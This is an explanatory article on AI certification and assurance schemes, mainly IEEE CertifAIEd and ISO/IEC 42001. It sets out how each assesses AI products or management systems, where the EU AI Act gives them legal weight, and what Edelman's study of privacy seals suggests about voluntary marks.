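# IEEE CertifAIEd compared with other AI assurance and certification schemes

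## What an AI certificate attests and who recognises it

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary AI certification programme from the IEEE Standards Association, the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body. Assessors check an AI product against a set of ethical criteria, and a product that passes may carry a mark. The programme also certifies people. Other organisations certify how a company manages its AI, some countries have set up their own schemes, and private firms sell AI audits. All of these exist to give outsiders a reason to trust AI they cannot inspect themselves. They differ in what the assessor examines, and even more in who recognises the result.

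### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The terms predate AI and can be explained using an electric kettle. Assurance is any activity that gives others evidence-based grounds to trust a claim, here the maker's claim that the kettle is safe. Conformity assessment is the narrower activity of checking whether the kettle meets stated requirements, such as those of a safety standard on insulation and automatic switch-off. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria. An auditor might compare the factory's test records with the standard and produce a list of faults rather than a certificate. Certification is a written statement by an independent third party that the kettle meets the requirements. Accreditation is formal confirmation, usually by a national accreditation body, that the certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditation body never examines the kettle,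 so a company that advertises an "accredited" product is confusing accreditation with certification.

It also matters who does the checking. A manufacturer that tests its own kettle carries out a first-party assessment. A supermarket chain that inspects the kettle before ordering it carries out a second-party assessment, because the chain has a customer's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of both maker and buyer, and only a third party can certify in the strict sense. European law still relies on first-party assessment for many consumer products and for most high-risk AI.

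A certifier can certify the kettle, the factory's management system or the inspector who works there. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish separate rules for certifiers of each:

- **Products.** ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. The certifier evaluates the product itself, and someone who took no part in that evaluation decides on the certificate.
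- **Management systems.** ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation controls an area of its work. The certifier audits the organisation in two stages, returns at least once a year and repeats the full exercise every three years.
- **Persons.** ISO/IEC 17024 applies to bodies that certify people, who show their competence by examination or similar means and must renew the certificate after a set period.

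A management-system certificate for a kettle factory is evidence that someone is responsible for safety, that staff record faults and that managers review them. It is only indirect evidence about any particular kettle. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum brought together the experts in the Certification Working Group, whose *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reports that buyers often mistake this kind of certificate for a product certificate. The mistake matters for AI because a company with excellent procedures can still release a model that treats one group of applicants badly.

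The better-known AI schemes fall on both sides of that line:

| Scheme | Owner | Object certified |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE Standards Association | AI products, services and systems; people |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO and IEC, which own the standard but issue no certificates | An organisation's AI management system |
| Responsible AI Institute certification | Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation | AI systems |
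| Malta's national certification | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | AI systems |

Malta's certification scheme was the first national one for AI systems, according to *RAI Certification*, a guide by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In Germany, several bodies have published criteria that assessors can apply to AI. Third-party auditors elsewhere use a range of criteria and often issue a report without a certificate.

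### Three kinds of recognition

A certificate has value only if somebody acts on it, and the simplest case is a buyer asking for one. The Certification Working Group found little such demand in 2024 and thought this was the main reason so few firms had invested in certifying AI. It suggested that a large government agency could give suppliers a reason to apply by announcing, even a year or two ahead, that it would prefer certified systems. Insurers might also create demand. The group cited the reinsurer Munich Re, which covers some risks of AI underperformance, and the start-up Armilla AI, which sells warranties on measures such as a model's accuracy and fairness.

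Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can also provide recognition by vouching for the certifier. Each accredits a certifier for a stated scope, so a firm accredited to certify information security must apply again to be accredited for AI. Accreditation is good evidence that the certifier applies its criteria competently, but much weaker evidence that the criteria are the right ones.

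A certificate or standard is recognised most strongly when a law gives it legal effect. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which gives voluntary marks little recognition.

### How conformity works under the EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for these systems covering risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. Before a system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment under Article 43.

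For most of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists in Annex III, that assessment is first-party, meaning that the provider checks its own system, signs a declaration and takes responsibility for it. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a third-party assessor designated by a member state. AI inside a product that already has its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that such a product does not need a notified body just because it contains high-risk AI. It also lets notified bodies designated under those older product laws assess the AI in such products, under certain conditions,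 for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, which write and publish it. The Commission then reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once the standard is cited, a system built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to show why.

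CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026. Lawmakers gave the delay as one of their reasons for the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

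By late 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the Commission's citation on 14 October. A week later, Parliament's researchers found that the other standards were still in development. The draft on risk management, for example, was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. The only standard with legal force therefore concerns how a provider runs its organisation. A provider who wants the presumption of conformity for qualities of the system itself, such as its data or accuracy, has no standard to follow yet.

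More standards will come, perhaps quickly. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 35 documents in development at the responsible committee and 18 published, though most of those published have no legal role under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a favourable public enquiry could skip the final vote, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves time but sacrifices some scrutiny. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

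A voluntary mark gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that presumption comes from following standards that the Commission has cited. A scheme owner cannot confer it, however demanding its criteria are. A hiring system with a CertifAIEd mark must still go through conformity assessment under Article 43. So must one from a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since the Commission has not cited that standard. Where EU law does accept evidence from another regime, lawmakers have written the link into the text. For example, high-risk systems that meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting those of the AI Act. An applicant for a voluntary mark may be able to reuse the evidence it gathered, which could save real work, but the regulator does not have to defer to the mark itself.

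### The trouble with voluntary seals

When no law backs a mark, its value depends on how the certifier behaves. The certifier has an incentive to be lenient, because applicants pay it, each refusal loses a customer, and strict rules deter others from applying. The firms with the most to gain from a mark may also be those that customers would otherwise distrust. Economists call the result adverse selection, meaning that the people who seek an arrangement are disproportionately those it suits badly.

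Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. The test rests on a simple piece of probability. Write $t$ for "the site is trustworthy" and $s$ for "the site has a seal". By Bayes' rule, seeing a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites hold seals more often than untrustworthy ones do, $P(s \mid t) > P(s \mid \bar{t})$. That is equivalent to

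$$P(t \mid s) > P(t \mid \bar{s}),$$

which means that sites with a seal are trustworthy more often than sites without one. Adverse selection predicts that this inequality fails.

To measure trustworthiness, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically, gave each web form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. He matched the results for roughly half a million popular sites with the membership lists of two seal programmes. In the better-known programme, TRUSTe, 50 of the 924 certified sites in the sample (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The gap remained after he controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. The share of untrustworthy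 members had also grown, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor visited.

The rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, about 1%. Both programmes charged applicants, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so the fee alone cannot explain the difference. Edelman attributed it to how each programme checked applicants. BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail and required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, while TRUSTe relied on what applicants reported about themselves. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

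TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and the result could still hold, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for conduct that TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as bombarding users with email. Edelman accepted this but answered that visitors read a seal as a sign of general good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The comparison with BBBOnLine is less certain than the main finding. It depends on three bad sites, the advantage was not statistically significant, and the estimate was reversed among the more complex sites.

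Modern certification has safeguards that TRUSTe lacked or barely used. An outside body accredits the certifier and can withdraw that status. Surveillance audits catch firms that complied only for the first audit. A public register lets a buyer check that a certificate is genuine, current and for the right product, which addresses forgery, one of the drawbacks of AI certification that CSIRO lists. These measures probably reduce the problem, since they address the weaknesses Edelman found, but there is little direct evidence. Comparing a stricter seal with a looser one does not test the effect of accreditation. Accreditation bodies also charge the certifiers they oversee, although EU law limits the temptation to be lenient by allowing only one such body per country and barring it from making a profit.

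Strict certification also has drawbacks. BBBOnLine's programme had a backlog, reported only 631 certificates and closed to new applicants before Edelman's paper appeared. Edelman suggested that regulators might instead make certifiers liable for negligent certificates, or publish complaints about certified sites.

### What credible AI certification would need

The Certification Working Group began by asking what an AI certificate should attest. In the group's view, standards committees can describe how a company should make decisions about AI, but they have no mandate to decide what counts as responsible. Governments do have that mandate, and until they set objectives, certifiers will not know what to look for and buyers will be unable to compare certificates. The group cited a count of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, and complained that assessors were using guidance such as the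 US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework as certification requirements. Most such guidance was never meant for that, and it may be much less thorough than a text written for the purpose.

The group's most practical proposal was joint certification, in which one set of rules would cover both the management system and the specific product. The case for it is good, because examining only the product will miss risks that nobody has thought to test for, and a fault in the product may go unnoticed if only the organisation is examined. The group also wanted certifiers and companies that sell compliance software to disclose more about their methods, and it wanted agreement on who is responsible for what when one firm builds a product on another firm's model. Some of its members had a stake in these proposals. The Responsible AI Institute runs a certification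 programme, and Armilla AI and the accounting firm Ernst & Young also contributed, which is a reason to give less weight to the group's call for governments to stimulate demand.

The group also listed technical difficulties that exist regardless of anyone's interests. Unlike a kettle, an AI system keeps changing after release because developers update it, its data shift, and users' behaviour feeds back into it, so a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the system in use by June. Outputs are often probabilistic, which makes them hard to judge as a pass or fail. Many products contain a pre-trained model whose training data the applicant has never seen and the certifier cannot obtain. For the near term, the group recommended that certifiers work around these problems with process analysis, impact assessment and continued surveillance after certification, while researchers look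 for better ways to test the systems themselves.

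## How IEEE CertifAIEd assesses and certifies a product

CertifAIEd grew out of the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), which IEEE dates to 2018. IEEE still calls the AI products, services and systems it assesses "autonomous intelligent systems", or AIS. Volunteers first wrote criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and later added privacy. *The Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (Hessami, 2024) also lists a fifth set, on responsible governance, but IEEE's programme pages include only the other four.

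IEEE now runs the programme in several tiers. A company can have a product certified and use the mark. A person can take a course and an exam to become a certified professional, and then a practical "master class" to become a lead assessor. A lead assessor who buys a licence can also review a product and have it listed as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE describes this as a basic review, between no audit and certification, and states that such assessments "do not meet the requirements" of a certified product. Both kinds of product carry the CertifAIEd name, so a buyer has to check whether a product is certified or only assessed.

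### The four phases

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* sets out four phases for a product. The first is an enquiry, in which an IEEE authorised assessor meets the applicant and they agree on which product to assess, how people use it, and the timetable and budget.

In the next step, ethical profiling, the assessor and the applicant work through 26 values, such as dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. For each value, they consider concrete situations in which the product might support or undermine it, and estimate how likely and severe the effects would be. The resulting profile determines which sets of criteria ("suites") apply and how many of their requirements the product must meet.

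In the assessment phase, the assessor gives the applicant the criteria, and the applicant collects evidence for each. The assessor explains what the requirements mean and comments on the evidence. The applicant then writes a Case for Ethics, a document that sets out the evidence for each applicable criterion and argues that the product meets it.

The last phase is certification. An IEEE-authorised certifier independently reviews the Case for Ethics and writes an assessment report, which may suggest improvements. If the product passes, the certifier issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to a registry.

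The assessor therefore acts partly as a coach, while the certifier makes the decision, a separation of roles similar to the one ISO/IEC 17065 requires. Profiling is the weak point because a lower risk profile means fewer criteria, which gives the applicant a reason to argue for one. The certifier gets involved only after the applicant has gathered evidence to fit that profile. Assessors may also sell advice on meeting the criteria if they keep it separate from an assessment, according to an IEEE flyer.

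IEEE's *Certificate of Completion* (2025) states that finishing the assessor training course does not by itself authorise anyone to assess or certify. IEEE's *Certificate of Recognition* (2025) shows that a lead assessor's authorisation lasts two years.

### The four criteria suites

Each suite consists of "drivers", which promote the quality in question, and "inhibitors", which undermine it. IEEE's volunteers included inhibitors because limits on staff, management or technology can defeat good intentions.

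| Suite | Concern | Drivers | Inhibitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Openness about the values in a system's design and the choices behind it | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | The responsibility of people and organisations for what a system does | 5 | 3 |
| Algorithmic bias | Systematic errors that create unfair outcomes | 6 | 1 |
| Privacy | The private life and public identity of individuals, groups and communities | 7 | 5 |

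Some requirements are concrete. In the transparency suite, IEEE (2022) requires that users know when they are dealing with an AI system that they might mistake for a person, and forbids companies to use trade secrets as a reason to avoid transparency. In the accountability suite, IEEE (2022) asks for an emergency "red button" procedure and lists "rubber stamping", meaning an ethics policy that exists only in name, as an inhibitor. A company can show that it takes its policy seriously with minutes of board meetings on ethics. The privacy suite from IEEE (2022) covers what happens to data and models when a company retires a system.

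All four suites begin with governance, and the evidence for it includes charts showing who is responsible for what. CertifAIEd certifies a product, but its assessors also look at part of the organisation. This brings it somewhat closer to the joint certification that the Certification Working Group proposed, although the assessors do not audit the whole management system.

### The bias suite in detail

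IEEE (2022) requires a company to show that it has looked for harmful bias, can justify what remains and can correct new problems. It does not require a system to be free of bias, which it treats as impossible because every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic, such as race or sex. It also allows deliberate differences in treatment, as when a medical system needs different procedures for male and female patients.

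The six drivers translate into these demands:

- **Governance:** the company names people responsible for bias and gives them adequate resources.
- **Clarity of operation:** it states the system's purpose, intended users and acceptable level of performance.
- **Context alignment:** it does not move a system to a new setting without tuning it and repeating the tests there.
- **Protected characteristics:** it explains why the system uses any of them and which alternatives it explored.
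- **Monitoring:** it tracks the system's outcomes over time and defines what would trigger an intervention.
- **Maintaining an acceptable bias profile:** it has trained staff and a process for correcting bias that they find.

The only inhibitor is a lack of transparency about the process. Its inclusion rules out, for example, citing intellectual property to block an investigation into bias.

An annex to the specification labels each requirement as mandatory ("normative") or recommended ("instructive") and assigns it to duty holders. These are the developer who builds a component, the integrator who combines components into a system, the operator who runs it, the maintainer who services it, and the regulator. One company may have several of these roles.

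The annex also gives each requirement an impact level. A low-impact product must meet the smallest subset of requirements, a medium-impact product a larger set, and a high-impact product all of them. A product is high-impact if it is likely to cause injury or harm to well-being, health, safety, security or welfare.

All seven entries in the annex are mandatory and marked high-impact, so the annex does not show what the lighter levels involve. If we read it literally, none of the published bias requirements would apply to a low-impact product. The lighter subsets presumably come from more detailed criteria that IEEE has not published. The published accountability requirements are also all marked high-impact. But IEEE marked the published transparency requirements low-impact, so they apply to any product assessed under that suite. Two of them, on simulating and modelling how people will use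 the system, are only recommended.

Monitoring is a good example of how the evidence works. A company might submit simulation results, a log of user complaints, successful tests against benchmarks, and contract clauses that say who answers for a failure to monitor. The evidence then receives a score on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Exceeds baseline requirements |
| 4 | Sustains baseline requirements |
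| 3 | Meets baseline requirements (usual pass mark) |
| 2 | Needs improvement |
| 1 | Does not meet requirements |

Especially risky elements may need a score above 3, and context alignment has its own scale from 0 to 2. A product must also have no "critical findings". IEEE describes the overall score as an aggregate of lower-level goals but gives no formula, so outsiders cannot tell whether a strong result on one goal can offset a weak result on another.

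The public criteria set no numerical limit on bias. The company chooses and justifies its own thresholds. Suppose a hiring tool recommends women at 70% of the rate at which it recommends men. Whether the tool passes would depend on the company's justification and the assessor's view of it, and two competent assessors could well disagree.

### Vienna's email classifier

IEEE (2021) announced on 15 November 2021 that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark. The assessment covered one email classifier at Wiener Stadtwerke, a city-owned utility group. The group's energy supplier receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Sorting them by hand into about 15 categories took one person a full working day, even at less than 30 seconds per email. Wiener Stadtwerke trained the classifier on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted. The classifier assigns each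 new email to a category, but a member of staff still reads the email and decides what to do.

Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, described the assessment in an article for IEEE. The company explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts, who rated how likely it was to undermine each of the 26 values. They judged the system low-risk and chose only the accountability suite, which they considered the most relevant of the four. The low rating also meant that only part of that suite applied.

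This still left 43 criteria. Some were technical, such as error analysis and the tuning of the model's settings, and others concerned the organisation, such as human authority and the avoidance of delay. The company supplied technical documentation, screenshots, strategy papers and meeting minutes, and its Case for Ethics was 150 pages long. Slides from an Austrian finance ministry (BMF) event, *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2022), describe this step as quite a bit of work. The panel commented on each criterion, and IEEE's report confirmed that the system merited certification.

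The pilot suggests that a company can find evidence for rather abstract criteria and that outside experts can judge that evidence. Schabus found the process practical and the scrutiny sufficient, though he was describing an assessment that his own employer had passed.

The pilot did not include the privacy suite, although customer emails contain personal data. It also did not include the bias suite, which might have revealed, for instance, whether the classifier misroutes more emails from people who write poor German. The stakes were low, since a misrouted email would usually just delay the reply. Vienna's success is therefore weak evidence that CertifAIEd could handle a hiring or lending system well. It is also weak evidence about the current division of roles, because in the pilot the same panel rated the risks and judged the evidence.

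### Digicust and the link to IEEE 7000

TÜV SÜD (2024), a German testing and certification company, announced its first CertifAIEd certificate in October 2024. The recipient was Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance. The process took about a year and ended in summer 2024.

This case shows that a commercial partner can carry out an assessment, which matters because IEEE wants partners to license its criteria and sell assessments at their own prices. It shows less about how strict the assessment was, because TÜV SÜD mentioned all four suites without saying which ones Digicust's product had to satisfy or how it scored.

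The certificate on IEEE's website applies only to version 06.2024 of the DEXTER IDP software, so it may not cover the version customers use now.

TÜV SÜD also stated that the CertifAIEd criteria derive from IEEE 7000-2021, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, but this is probably too strong. The bibliography of the bias suite lists draft reports from ECPAIS trials in September 2019, two years before the date of the standard, and does not list IEEE 7000-2021. IEEE presents the 7000 series as a complement to the certification. The two share a background in IEEE's work on AI ethics and may well share ideas. However, a CertifAIEd mark does not certify that a company followed IEEE 7000-2021, or show conformity with IEEE 7003-2024, the separate standard on algorithmic bias that IEEE (2025) published in January 2025.

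### How strict the assessment is

CertifAIEd looks much stricter than TRUSTe's privacy seal, which relied on self-reporting. A CertifAIEd applicant must support each criterion with evidence, and a certifier reviews the file after the assessor has worked on it. Producing 150 pages for a low-risk email classifier is a burden.

Most of the evidence nevertheless comes from the applicant, largely as documents. The accountability suite also provides for interviews with employees and business partners, audit reports and external studies. But the published process does not require the assessor or certifier to test the system independently. A diligent reviewer should notice a missing policy or an implausible test report. It would be harder to spot that a company tested its system on unrepresentative data, and the reviewer could easily miss a harmful behaviour that the company never looked for.

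Outsiders also cannot see most of what an applicant has to prove. IEEE has published only the top level of criteria in each suite, not the one or two more detailed levels beneath it. The public accountability specification has eight entries, whereas Wiener Stadtwerke had to address 43 criteria even though its system qualified for reduced requirements. IEEE has a commercial reason to withhold the rest, since it licenses the material to partners, but without it researchers and buyers cannot judge whether the criteria are demanding enough.

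The specifications also have modest status. Each of the four comes from a group of experts, and the bias suite carries the notice "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It has not gone through IEEE's consensus process for standards. The working group for bias has about ten listed members, and volunteers held 16 workshops to develop the underlying scheme. That might be enough to produce good criteria, but the IEEE name does not mean that the wider engineering profession has agreed on them.

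IEEE argues that the criteria should be tailored to risk because a uniform checklist would burden harmless products without making anyone safer. The accountability suite gives the example of an AI chip in a thermostat, which needs a focused review during design and manufacture. A healthcare robot or a system for personnel decisions needs human review throughout its life. These priorities seem right to me, and tailoring the criteria could make certification affordable for small firms.

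CertifAIEd marks are hard to compare because a product assessed on accountability alone can carry the same mark as one assessed on all four suites. Digicust's certificate, for example, lists its subject only as "AI Ethics". To find out what a mark covers, a buyer should ask for the assessment report.

### Accreditation, expiry and follow-up

No national accreditation body appears to oversee CertifAIEd. Neither Digicust's certificate nor IEEE's descriptions of the programme name one. According to IEEE's *Press Releases*, the Standards Council of Canada accredited the IEEE Standards Association in August 2024, but for developing standards, not for certifying products. UNICEF's December 2025 guidance on AI and children refers to CertifAIEd (IEEE, 2026), which may help the programme's reputation, but UNICEF does not check the certifiers' work.

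It is also unclear how long a product's mark lasts. The accountability suite mentions a "period of validity" without giving its length, and Digicust's certificate has no expiry date. IEEE's account of the four phases ends with the mark and the registry entry, and includes no surveillance audit. The bias suite requires companies to monitor their own systems, but this is a weaker safeguard than repeat checks by a certifier. IEEE is stricter with people, whose professional certificates expire after three years.

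IEEE also accepts no liability for the product certificate and gives no warranty with it. Making certifiers liable for negligent certificates, as Edelman suggests, would therefore change the programme considerably.

### Fees and uptake

IEEE publishes fixed prices for most of the programme, with fees for individuals on its professional certification page and fees for listings on its licensing page. For full product certification, IEEE says only that cost and duration depend on size and scope.

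| Item | Fee in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Professional certificate and exam | $499 for IEEE members, $649 for others |
| Self-study course for the exam | $699 for IEEE members, $799 for others |
| Lead assessor's licence | $999 a year |
| "Assessed with" product listing | $499 a year per assessment |
| Upgrade from a listing to full certification | $2,999 once, minus the listing fee |

Becoming a certified professional through self-study costs a member $1,198 and a non-member $1,448. Lead assessors who already held the credential on 1 February 2026 could get their first year's licence for free. The listing fee may not cover the assessor's charge.

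Most figures on uptake are counts of people. IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries in a press release of 21 November 2024. IEEE Spectrum, the institute's magazine, put the number at more than 300 in December 2025. In November 2026, the registry of certified professionals had about 240 entries, including a few duplicates. About 20 of the entries showed a higher credential, such as lead assessor. IEEE reorganised its credentials between these counts, so they do not show whether the number of qualified assessors has risen or fallen.

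Far less information is public about certified products. IEEE's programme page links to a registry of them but gives no total. Vienna's classifier and Digicust's software are two documented cases, and Hessami mentions pilots in community and financial services, which may or may not have led to certificates. The large number of trained people shows that professionals want the credential, but it is poor evidence that companies want the mark or that buyers ask for it.

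## ISO/IEC 42001 and the Responsible AI Institute's certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems. Certification to the standard covers an organisation, while a CertifAIEd mark covers a product. The Responsible AI Institute also set out to certify individual systems, using a published formula to decide which ones pass. In 2023 the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, tested both the draft standard and the institute's scheme on one financial institution.

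### What the standard requires

An organisation first decides which parts of the business and which AI systems its management system will cover. For everything in scope, it assesses what could go wrong and how likely and serious that would be, then decides what to do about it. A separate AI system impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For example, a lender's risk assessment might focus on bad loans and lawsuits, while its impact assessment would have to cover the effects on applicants who cannot get a mortgage.

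The organisation then selects controls, which are measures to manage those risks, such as checks on data quality. An annex to the standard lists controls for reference. In a statement of applicability, the organisation records which controls it uses and why it left others out. It must also audit itself at planned intervals, and senior managers must review how well the system is working.

The standard prescribes little about how to do any of this. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), the accounting firm EY had to translate the draft into concrete activities and documents before it could assess anyone. Participants were also unsure what words such as "bias" and "organization" covered. The council passed this feedback on to the international committee, but the final text did not incorporate it.

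### From application to recertification

According to NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, the certifier first works out how long the audit should take. The certifier sets a base time from the number of employees involved with AI at any point in its life cycle, then adjusts it by percentages for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on outside suppliers.

In stage 1, auditors review the documents and check whether the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls are ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they examine whether the organisation does what its documents describe and whether those practices work. At a lender, auditors might check in stage 1 whether a procedure for impact assessments exists, and in stage 2 whether staff followed it for the lending model. The usual yearly surveillance audits follow certification, with recertification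 every three years.

Certifiers at first had only the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules specific to AI (ISO, 2025). An auditor now needs at least four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, at least one year of work on AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. One year with AI is not much, although the team as a whole must have the expertise to cover the client's systems. During a transition period that can run to the end of 2027, certifiers choosing a team leader can accept experience of three information-security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

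ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers face stricter independence rules than CertifAIEd assessors. They may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, carry out those clients' internal audits, or outsource the certification work. CertifAIEd assessors, by contrast, comment on evidence as applicants submit it.

Clients can ask to withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system properly without that material, and the audit goes ahead only if it can. An auditor may therefore reach a favourable conclusion without seeing a model's code. This is defensible for an audit of a management system, but a buyer might not expect it.

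ISO/IEC 42006 is also meant to prevent the confusion between management-system and product certificates that the Certification Working Group complained about. Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

### A lender with a gap between men and women

Suppose that a lender's model approves 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group:

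$$\frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.70$$

The model approves women for loans at 70% of the rate for men. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, it approves 600 men and 420 women.

This lender could still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the standard sets no limit on such gaps. Auditors would check whether the lender had assessed the risk of unfair decisions, considered the effects on applicants, chosen suitable controls and monitored the results. If it had measured the gap and its managers had recorded their reasons for accepting it, the auditors could find that the lender met every requirement. If it had never looked for a gap, the auditors would fault the missing assessment rather than the ratio. The lender could also leave the lending model out of scope and certify only its management of, say, a customer-service chatbot.

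The ratio alone does not show that the model is unfair. Imagine that it looks only at income and treats men and women with the same income identically:

| Applicants | Approval rate | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| Lower income | 30% | 25% | 70% |

Men's overall approval rate is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and women's is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 30% = 42%. A model that marked down anyone who had taken a career break might produce the same totals. People may disagree about whether the first model is acceptable, but the second would be much harder to defend. An outsider cannot learn from the certificate which model the lender uses.

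If the assessor had selected the bias suite, CertifAIEd's criteria would require the lender to justify this particular gap, for this model, to someone outside the company. The criteria set no numerical limit either, so the lender might well pass with the income explanation.

Defenders of management-system certification can reply that a lender has many models and keeps changing them, so product certificates soon go out of date. A working management system makes the lender assess every new or retrained model, and auditors return within about a year to check whether it did. A large bank could hardly pay for a separate certification every time it updated a model.

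This is a good argument for certifying management systems, but it depends on the organisation knowing which models it has. The Standards Council of Canada reports that identifying them was the biggest difficulty in its pilot. Models can come from a vendor, be embedded in older business systems, or sit in departments that do not normally build software. A model missing from the inventory will probably get no impact assessment.

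The council concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) says that, for higher-risk uses, organisations should combine it with a sector scheme that has testable criteria and sampling rules, like those in forestry and food safety. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this by letting product certifiers use the management-system certificate as evidence instead of repeating the same checks.

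### Who has a certificate, and for what

Uptake is hard to measure because ISO keeps no register of certificates. The best source is ISO's annual survey, which first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition (*ISO Survey 2025*, a 2026 announcement by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies). The survey counts only valid certificates from accredited certifiers at the end of 2025. Counts that rely on the international CertSearch database can miss some of these certificates, because DAkkS, the German accreditation body, does not require its certifiers to use it (DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*).

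Figures from companies are less reliable. In *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, the Malaysian technology firm Aventra Group announced in October 2026 that it was among fewer than 400 organisations worldwide certified to ISO/IEC 42001. It gave no source, and as a newly certified firm it had a reason to make certification sound exclusive. Still, the total is probably small for a certification scheme. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) puts the number of certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, at 96,709. Even if the true total for ISO/IEC 42001 were ten times Aventra's figure, it would be only about 4% of that number.

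Many more organisations are interested in the standard than are certified to it. BSI (2026), a British certifier, reports from its own research that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard. "Taking steps" could mean very little, though, and BSI has a commercial interest in showing demand for certification.

More certifiers are now accredited to certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI announced in November 2025 that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Dutch accreditation body had both accredited it, as reported in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). It gained accreditation from the US body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), on 10 March 2026. The German certifier DQS (2026) announced its ANAB accreditation two weeks earlier. In July, the French company Bureau Veritas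 reported in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that it had accreditation from Accredia, the Italian body. By September, the joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*.

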